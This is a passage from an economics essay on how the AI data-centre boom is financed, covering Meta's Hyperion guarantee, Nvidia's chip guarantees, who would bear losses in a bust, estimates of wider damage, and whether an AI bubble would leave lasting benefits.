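The largest known example is Meta's Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana that costs about $27 billion. A joint venture owns the campus. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital holds 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, which keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta will lease the whole campus. Lichtenberg reports that the project's bonds are rated A+ and yield 6.58%, which is high for that rating.

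The bonds run until 2049, but Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. That alone would be a poor deal for the bondholders, because Meta could leave in year five and few other tenants would want a campus of that size in rural Louisiana. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta must pay the venture the difference, up to a limit and under certain conditions. For example, if the agreed sum in year five were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $10 billion.

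Shaping Tomorrow puts the guarantee at $28 billion, about the cost of the campus, and notes that Meta records no liability for it. A company records such a guarantee only when it thinks it will probably have to pay. That's reasonable accounting while Meta intends to stay, but Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing, and other companies would probably need less then too, so the guarantee would fall due at a bad time for Meta. Still, the guarantee makes the bonds much safer, because Meta earns enough from advertising to pay $28 billion. The guarantee covers buildings, power and cooling, which last for decades, but not chips.

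Nvidia has taken on the riskier part. According to the Fed, chip makers can guarantee the residual value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, describes this as common practice. Nvidia guarantees some neoclouds minimum rents. Until April 2032, it must also buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia reached agreements in principle with six financial firms, which aim to raise more than $500 billion over time to finance AI infrastructure.

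In the loan example, suppose Nvidia has guaranteed the cluster's value at 70. The lender sells it for 50, Nvidia pays 20, and the lender loses 10 instead of 30. A lender who trusts the guarantee will accept a higher advance rate, so the neocloud can buy more chips and Nvidia sells more.

The guarantee depends on Nvidia being able to pay when it is called on. Nvidia would owe money because the price of used chips had collapsed, and used chips tend to be cheap when demand for new ones is weak. The $500 billion is a target for total financing, not a sum that Nvidia has guaranteed. But if Nvidia had guaranteed $500 billion of chips at 70% of their price, and they sold for 50%, it would owe $100 billion. That is more than its total revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, and it would come due as its sales were falling. Nvidia might well survive this, but its guarantee is still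 much weaker insurance than one from a company outside the AI industry would be.

### Who would take the losses

A data centre's debt usually comes in slices. Suppose that senior lenders provided 60 of the 80 in the loan example, and junior lenders provided the other 20 at a higher interest rate. The senior lenders get their money back first. If the cluster sells for 70, the junior lenders lose 10 and the senior lenders lose nothing. If it sells for 40, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose 20.

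Lichtenberg reports that the riskier slices are mostly in high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies, which are American funds that lend to medium-sized companies and sell shares to savers. Some business development companies were already limiting withdrawals in the autumn of 2026, according to 樊. The limits stop a run on the fund, but savers can't get at their money, and the fund has little to lend.

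Banks' exposure is mostly indirect. The largest American banks together have close to $1 trillion at stake, spread across large technology companies, developers, single-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and electricity companies. Fed governor Michael Barr said that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk resides", so investors may sell everything that might be affected.

Borrowing has already enlarged the losses of one AI investor. Colliander reports that Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund that had borrowed to bet on AI, nearly collapsed in July 2026, and that its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. A fund that borrows as much as its clients put in loses 78% of their money when its shares fall by 39%, so share prices may have fallen much less than the fund's assets did. The damage does not seem to have spread much, since the Nasdaq set a record three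 months later. But the fund was betting mainly on share prices, which recovered, and a lender left with unwanted chips might wait much longer for their prices to recover.

### Why bubbles on credit end worse

The best historical evidence on debt and bubbles is *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor. They used records of share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They then compared how economies fared after bubbles with and without unusually fast growth in bank lending beforehand.

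Share price bubbles did fairly little harm unless they came with a credit boom. In those cases, recessions were deeper, recoveries were slower, and financial crises were more likely. Housing bubbles financed by credit did the most harm.

The likely reason is that falling shares make their owners poorer but leave them with no debt to repay, while a borrower whose house or chip cluster is worth less than the loan has to cut spending to keep up the payments, or stops paying. If the borrower stops paying, the lender has less money for other borrowers, including those with no connection to AI.

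By this measure, the American economy in 2026 isn't obviously in danger. Jordà and colleagues measured bank lending to the whole economy, and 樊 reports that total American business debt has been falling slowly as a share of GDP. Household debt has been falling too, and is below its historical median. The AI borrowing is large and recent, but so far it has replaced other borrowing more than it has added to the total.

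Much of the money for AI also comes from bonds and funds instead of banks. The 2001 telecoms bust involved a great deal of bond debt, and only a mild recession followed in the United States. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because borrowers and lenders in private credit are still likely to cut back when loans go bad. The researchers' data also come mostly from periods when banks did most of the lending, so they provide little evidence about a crisis that starts among private credit funds.

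### Estimates of the wider damage

The most quoted estimate is one that Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published in the Economist in October 2025. Gopinath calculated that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. American consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two points, not counting any fall in investment.

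American households spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 3.5% drop in that spending is roughly $0.7 trillion, or between three and four cents for each dollar of lost wealth. Economists' usual estimates are in that range. The result depends mainly on the assumed size of the crash. If shares fell half as far, the same method would give half the damage.

Unlike Gopinath's estimate, the ECB's scenario from May 2026 depends on AI debt. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit, together with a sell-off in shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies.

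| Scenario | What it assumes | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Share prices fall as in the dot-com crash | Over $35tn of wealth worldwide, and two points off American growth |
| IMF, January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit | 0.4 points off global growth |
| ECB, May 2026 | A severe private credit shock that spreads to other markets | Euro area pension funds lose 5–6% of their assets, insurers about 4%, banks at most 1.3% of their equity |

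The scenarios measure different things, so they can't be averaged. The ECB's scenario measures the solvency of financial firms. In it, private credit did little direct damage, and most of the losses for insurers and pension funds came from the fall in other markets. The scenario also predates the surge in borrowing in the second half of 2026.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, takes a more alarming view. It warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as 2008 did, according to The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be*. One reason to take the warning seriously is the size of the private credit market. The ECB put the US market at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis. But it also said the two differ because subprime lending was a much larger share of the economy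 at the time, and private credit funds borrow little themselves and can't easily suffer a run.

Share prices depend on very fast profit growth, which makes a large fall easier to imagine. ECB president Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament in November that analysts expected earnings per share in the S&P 500's technology sector to grow by around 45% a year for the next three to five years. At that rate, they would triple in three years and grow more than sixfold in five. Even if profits doubled in three years, investors would be disappointed.

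Lagarde expects a bust to reach Europe mainly through shares, because European investors own little AI debt so far. American technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of the shares that investment funds, insurers and other non-banks in the euro area hold, according to Colliander. If those companies lost half their value, the investors' shareholdings would lose 8–13% of their value.

Central banks have room to cut interest rates in a bust, but they may be reluctant. According to the ECB's November review, major central banks are raising rates because expensive energy has pushed up inflation. If inflation is still high when the bust arrives, they would have to choose between fighting it and supporting demand. In that case, the slump that Rognlie and colleagues describe could begin long before rates reached zero.

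### How a bust could stay contained

Fed officials disagree about these risks. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed called the scale and speed of the spending potentially very worrisome, and Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed wondered whether AI was becoming too big to fail. John Williams of the New York Fed was not especially worried about debt, because highly profitable companies are doing much of the spending.

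Williams's point holds up reasonably well for the hyperscalers. If they halved their 2026 spending of over $800 billion and their other businesses held up, they would have about $400 billion a year to spare. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Two years of lower spending could in principle cover that debt, though these companies aren't all hyperscalers and Oracle is much weaker than Microsoft. Leases that had already started would use up some of the money.

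Some of the lending was also cautious. In *Tracking Data Center Debt*, bespokeinvest looked at 26 deals in which data centre owners sold bonds backed by their buildings and rents. The loans averaged a little over 50% of the value of the assets. On those terms, the lenders in the example would lose almost nothing if prices halved. But the 26 deals came to $17.5 billion, a tiny part of the borrowing, and owners who already have tenants can borrow this way more easily than neoclouds can.

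Banks look able to absorb a serious loss. The Fed called the American banking system sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers these exposures. The 2025 test assumed a severe recession and projected losses of more than $550 billion at 22 large banks, all of which stayed above their minimum capital. Banks' AI exposure, which includes loans to companies like Microsoft, would have to lose more than half its value to cause losses that large. In the euro area, bad loans were at a record low of 2.2% in September. The amount banks lend directly to private credit is less certain. The Financial Stability Board counted about $220 billion of credit lines, while commercial estimates run as high as $500 billion.

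Bank loans to private credit funds have some protection, because a fund's investors lose money first. If a fund lends out 100 and has borrowed 30 of it from a bank, the fund's loans have to lose 70% of their value before the bank loses anything. This is a large part of why banks do so well in the ECB's scenario.

The building boom is also smaller than the housing boom was. Torsten Slok of Apollo calculated that data centre investment was less than half of housing investment's 2005 peak of 6.6% of GDP, though it was growing faster. Millions of households had borrowed to buy homes, and they cut their spending when prices fell. Companies owe the AI debt, so far fewer people would have to cut their spending to repay it.

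Furman's estimate that the buildout has added only 0.3% to American GDP supports the same conclusion. If data centre investment returned to its old trend, the direct loss should be about that size. Including the extra spending caused by higher share prices raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6%. Gopinath's figure of two points is much higher, mainly because she assumes a crash that would wipe out far more wealth than shareholders have gained from the AI boom. Neither estimate includes the effects of a credit crunch.

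The hyperscalers' ability to pay their debts depends on cutting spending, which would hurt everyone else. If they halve their orders, their bondholders are safe, but Nvidia loses a large part of its sales just as its guarantees fall due, and developers with no tenant for their next building may default. Much of the lost work would be in Taiwan and South Korea, so Furman's figure barely reflects it.

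## Whether an AI bubble would leave lasting benefits

An AI bust would seriously hurt lenders, savers and workers, but the boom is also funding assets that will outlast it. Some investors and economists think these assets are valuable enough to make a bubble worthwhile. Most of them expect investors to lose money but argue that everyone else will gain more than investors lose.

### The case for a good bubble

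At a conference in Turin in October 2025, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called the AI boom an "industrial bubble" and contrasted it with banking bubbles like the one before 2008, which he said were simply bad, according to NDTV's *Amazon Boss Jeff Bezos Calls AI Boom 'Kind Of Industrial Bubble'*. His example of an industrial bubble that left benefits, The Hill reports, was biotechnology in the 1990s, when investors "all lost money" but patients got several life-saving drugs. Bezos is one of Amazon's largest shareholders, so he gains if people think well of the boom, though people with such an interest rarely call it a bubble.

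Carlota Perez, of University College London, supplied the theory behind this view in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century and thinks they follow a similar course:

1. A new technology appears, and investors put money into it before anyone knows which uses will pay.
2. Their enthusiasm grows into a bubble, which pays for a whole network, such as the railways, before any part of it can make a profit.
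3. The bubble bursts, and many of the builders go bankrupt.
4. Governments write new rules, companies learn to use what the builders left behind, and the gains spread through the economy. Perez calls this a golden age.

Perez is less optimistic about AI than the people who quote her. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), she said she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash", but a crash may not lead to a golden age. She thinks an AI crash could cause "gigantic instability" because global debt is more than three times GDP. Earlier golden ages also depended on politicians, who set up antitrust agencies and welfare states. She sees AI as an extension of the information technology revolution that began in the 1970s, which already had a great crash in 2000, so her pattern doesn't clearly imply that AI will have a golden age of its own.

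Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, partners at an investment firm, are more enthusiastic. Their book *Boom* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of bubble, as Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains. In a "mean-reversion" bubble, such as American subprime mortgages, investors bet that a familiar asset will do slightly better than usual. In an "inflection" bubble, they bet that the future will be very different from the past. Hobart and Huber think this second kind does less harm and more good.

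A bubble's benefits come mostly from coordination. A company that makes cooling equipment for AI chips needs data centres to sell to, the data centres need labs as tenants, and the labs need the chips. It would be unwise for any of them to invest first. In a bubble, each expects the others to invest, so they all invest at once. Many teams also try out ideas at the same time, so discoveries come sooner.

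Critics object to the book's definition of a bubble. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* notes that Hobart and Huber include the Manhattan Project, a government programme, but say little about tulips or Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024) finds the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because the new definition helps make it true. Hobart and Huber argue that a few huge successes pay for all the failures, but testing that would require a list of the failures.

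For AI, the whole argument has four parts:

1. The boom leaves something durable.
2. Because it is cheap after the bust, people find uses for it that they couldn't have afforded before.
3. Without the bubble, nobody would have built it, or not until much later.
4. The gains are larger than the damage from the bust plus whatever the money would otherwise have done.

### What outlasts the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, the same share as at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. The smaller items in the table come from a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The lifetimes are rough norms.

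| Part | Share of cost | Typical life | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | about 68% | Three to six years, perhaps more | Mostly other AI companies |
| Generators and turbines | about 6% | 25 years or so | Anyone who needs power, and the buyer can move them |
| Transformers | about 5% | 30 years or more | Electricity companies and factories |
| Backup power supplies | about 4% | Ten years or so | Other data centres |
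| Cooling | about 4% | 15 to 20 years | Data centres with similar equipment |
| Building, wiring, land and the rest | about 13% | Decades | Other data centres, sometimes factories or warehouses |

Generators, turbines and transformers are the parts most useful to people who don't run data centres, and they make up about 11% of the total. At that share, the five hyperscalers' spending in 2026 would include about $90 billion of such equipment, compared with the roughly $200 billion American electricity companies invest each year altogether. But many of the generators are diesel machines meant for power cuts and poorly suited to running all year.

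Microsoft's accounts show a similar split. About two-thirds of its capital spending in early 2026 went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, and the rest on assets that last fifteen years or more, according to Om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). CFO Dive reports that in July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its experience with them. That experience comes mostly from ordinary cloud buildings that Microsoft itself kept full, so it provides little evidence of what an AI site would be worth to an outside buyer.

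Perez doesn't count AI data centres as infrastructure, and told Transformer that they are more like very expensive steel plants. Railways and telegraph lines opened new markets to everyone who used them, whereas AI products reach customers over the existing internet. A rail network also becomes more valuable as it grows, because a new line brings passengers to the old ones, while a second data centre competes with the first.

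Location could also limit reuse. Companies often put AI data centres where land and electricity are cheap, while banks and websites usually want theirs near their users. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer about a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories and now houses a data centre, but he found it much harder to imagine a second use for the sites in rural Louisiana. One reader replied that distance matters little for AI. A signal from San Francisco to New Orleans and back takes about 51 milliseconds, and ChatGPT took about 530 to begin its answer. That is a good argument that another AI company could use the sites, but it doesn't help if demand for AI has collapsed.

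The buildings are also designed around particular chips. An ordinary server rack draws perhaps 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's AI racks of 2025 drew more than 120. Ordinary servers would work in a building made for AI racks, but most of the expensive cooling would sit unused. A building could also lack the power and cooling for later AI chips, since Nvidia announced plans in 2025 for racks drawing 600 kilowatts. The grid connection is probably the easiest part to reuse, because factories need electricity too and new connections take years.

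Stratechery considers power plants the most promising lasting benefit of an AI bubble. American electricity generation barely grew for two decades, and AI has given companies a strong reason to build more plants. If the investors go bankrupt, their solar or nuclear plants could still supply very cheap electricity for decades. Gas plants would help less, since their owners would still have to buy fuel.

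However, regulated utilities build many of the power plants and recover the cost from their customers. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant for a data centre that later closes. At 8% over 30 years, the plant costs about $89 million a year, or $178 a year for each of half a million households. The plant would still be there, but no bankruptcy would have wiped out its cost. Some regulators try to prevent this. In Ohio, one utility's new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years.

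Ideas outlast the equipment. Stratechery's example from the dot-com boom is a small feature that Microsoft added to its web browser in 1999 to beat a rival, Netscape. The feature let a page fetch new information without reloading, which made it practical to do office work in a browser. The AI boom has produced published training methods and models that anyone can download. These cost almost nothing to keep, though models go out of date quickly. The labs keep some of their best methods secret, but in Stratechery's view such secrets don't last long.

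An AI bust would also leave behind experienced workers. After the dot-com crash, start-ups could hire skilled developers who had been too expensive during the boom. This may be the most reliable benefit, because it doesn't depend on anyone buying the data centers.

### What cheap capacity would be used for

People use AI more when it gets cheaper. An essay on the Chinese site Huxiu says that the price of a given level of AI ability fell from $30 per million tokens in March 2023 to 10–15 cents in April 2025, while companies' spending on AI cloud services tripled between 2024 and 2025. Another Huxiu essay says that each 10% price cut raises use by 12–18%, which would increase total spending by 1–6%. Both figures are second-hand, but the changes in price and paid use in November 2026 fit the same range.

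Better models, software and chips explain most of that fall in price, and these improvements did not need a bust. The argument for bubbles depends on a further fall, caused by owners selling capacity for less than it cost to build. This would happen with chips, but only for a few years. In the $100 billion example, a second owner who paid a fifth of the original cost could charge two-fifths less until the chips needed replacing.

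The buildings would lower the price for much longer but by much less. That example needed about $39 billion of revenue a year, and only $3.8 billion of it paid for buildings and power connections. A buyer who got the buildings and connections for nothing but bought new chips at full price would still need about $35 billion, a saving of 10%. If running costs were a quarter as high as in the example, the saving would be about 16%. A railway's second owner was in a far better position, because most of what the first owner had paid for was still there. A site with a grid connection also saves years of waiting, though that is worth less in a bust, when fewer companies are in a hurry to build.

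Companies may struggle to use AI well even if it becomes cheaper. Uber's chief operating officer said in May 2026 that the company had spent its annual AI budget in four months, mostly on Anthropic's coding tool, without a clear link to more useful features for customers, according to Morningstar. Cheaper tokens would have made the budget last longer, but Uber would still have had to work out what to do with them. The start-ups most likely to find new uses also need investors, and Croucher (2026) warns in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that a long crash could cut off funding to promising start-ups as well as speculative ones.

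### Whether companies would have built it anyway

The best reason to think that markets build too little on their own is that innovators keep little of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that companies that introduced new technology in the American economy between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2% of its value, while nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. The companies started with about 7% of the gain, and competition then reduced their profits by about 20% a year.

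Suppose an invention saves its users $100 million a year. The inventor earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second, and about $31 million over ten years. Users save $1 billion over the same ten years and keep saving after the inventor's profit is gone. An investor who understood this would turn down many inventions that would greatly benefit everyone else. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* suggests that part of the 1990s technology bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much of the gains they would keep. If so, they funded things that careful investors would have turned down.

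Nordhaus's figure is a much stronger argument for spending on ideas than for spending on machines, and most AI money goes to machines. Competitors can copy a training method for free, but a chip's owner can charge for every hour that somebody uses it. The figure is also an average, and an extra dollar may bring much less benefit than the average one. If five labs are already training similar models, a sixth adds little that the other five wouldn't have found.

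A second argument is that optimism can push an economy somewhere it would never go by careful steps. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model that can settle in two places, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. Owners of capital save more as they get richer and accept lower returns. If their capital trades at what it cost to build, the return they require is

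r = ρ / (1 + θK),

where K is the amount of capital, ρ is the return they would want if they had almost none, and θ is how fast wealth lowers it.

Suppose ρ is 10%, θ is 1, and AI capital pays 20% a year but loses 12% to wear, leaving 8%. Owners accept that return once the capital stock K reaches 0.25. Above that threshold, investment is profitable and continues until there is little left for AI to do. Below it, sensible investors let the capital run down. A period of excessive optimism may push K past 0.25. Share prices can then fall without the economy returning to its low-capital state. If the optimism fades before K reaches the threshold, the extra capital wears out and leaves no lasting benefit. In the high-capital economy, workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of all income, while the investors who paid for the boom take the losses.

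The threshold depends heavily on how fast the capital wears out. If the capital lost 15% a year, it would leave only 5%, and the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 1. At 20% there would be no threshold. A chip that lasts six years loses about 17% of its cost a year, so the argument works better for buildings than for chips. Caballero's own figures are illustrations, and he doesn't estimate how close the actual economy is to any threshold.

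Building early also wastes more money on some assets than on others. If a town will need a power line in 2032 and someone builds it in 2027, the waste is five years of interest, or about 28% of the line's cost at 5% a year. Chips bought early waste more because computing keeps getting cheaper. If its cost halves every two years, a company that needs computing in 2030 could buy $100 of chips in 2026 or get the same work from $25 of chips bought in 2030, and the older chips would be nearly worn out by then.

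Some technologies have advanced without a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that the transistor spread without one, and the American government built the atomic bomb without speculators. Virtual reality, Stratechery's counterexample, might have benefited from a bubble. Stratechery asks whether many competing start-ups would have got further than Meta has with its huge losses. Perhaps they would have, or perhaps most people don't want to wear a headset.

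Some of the AI buildout would have happened without a bubble. On Furman's figures, nearly half of current American spending on data centres and computers only continues the trend of 2015–2022. Much of the rest responds to demand from paying customers, so a bubble could have caused only part of it.

### Other people's electricity, turbines and money

A bubble uses resources that others wanted, and electricity is the clearest case. Croucher cites research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which found that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Households pay the higher prices whether or not they use AI, and long before any bankruptcy lets buyers acquire power plants cheaply.

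GE Vernova has been raising its turbine prices, and the wait for gas turbines is long enough to delay data centres, The Information reports. A town that needs a new power station has to join the same queue. When factories can't expand quickly, some of the money spent in a boom goes to the turbine maker's shareholders through higher prices instead of into more power.

AI seems to have taken nearly all the growth in venture funding without reducing the amount that goes to other start-ups. It took about four-fifths of venture money in the first quarter of 2026, but that still left roughly $60 billion for companies outside AI, compared with a little over $50 billion a quarter in 2024, by Crunchbase's count. The comparison is imprecise because some start-ups now call themselves AI companies to help them raise funds.

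Bonds give more reason for concern. AI's share of highly rated corporate borrowing has grown while total business debt has fallen relative to the economy, so other companies are borrowing less. They may have less to invest in, or high interest rates may have deterred them. The second effect appears in Caballero's model, where the rush to build raises interest rates for as long as the optimism lasts.

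The lasting benefit of an AI bubble depends as much on what it displaces as on what it builds. *Credit, Land Speculation, and Long-Run Economic Growth* (2024) models a temporary property boom that investors believe will last, so they put money into property instead of productive capital. The boom looks good at the time but leaves later generations with lower wages. AI investment at least buys productive equipment, which supports Bezos's distinction between kinds of bubble. But if the money would otherwise have built a vaccine factory, the gain is only the difference in value between the AI equipment and the factory.

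Bezos's distinction between industrial and banking bubbles also gets weaker as lenders supply more of the money. An industrial bubble that ends in bad loans is partly a banking bubble, and bubbles financed by credit tend to do more damage when they burst.

### A useful technology and a worthwhile investment

AI could be useful without justifying this much investment now, because a technology's value doesn't determine how much of it to build, or when. Defenders of the boom often say that AI is real, and Bezos expects its benefits to be "gigantic". Private Debt Investor's *Is AI a bubble or is it a tech transformation?* describes a stronger argument as common: "Since AI infrastructure is a genuine breakthrough, it cannot be a bubble."

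Suppose the total value of AI to everyone, including customers, depends on spending as follows:

| Spending | Total value to everyone | Value minus spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 800 | 2,200 | 1,400 |

AI is very useful in both of the lower rows. But the second 400 of spending added only 200 of value, so the country would have been better off stopping at 400. Someone looking back from 2050 at 2,200 of value from 800 of spending will probably say the bubble was worth it, because they can't observe what would have happened if spending had stopped at 400.

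Few people would say that Britain should have done without its railways, but Casson's smaller hypothetical network would have served the country about as well.

A defender of bubbles can answer that the second 400 also pays for ideas, skills and power plants whose value nobody has counted. If those are worth another 500, the bottom row rises to 1,900 and the larger boom comes out ahead. That is a reasonable claim about AI, but general evidence that AI is useful doesn't support it, because the claim is about the extra spending. Relevant evidence would include the rent that the newest chips earn, how many more discoveries the extra money produces, and what happens to electricity bills.

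In 2026 customers paid rising rents even for chips from 2020, so there seems to have been demand for the capacity built by then. The orders for 2027 and 2028 are much larger, and their benefits have to be assessed separately.
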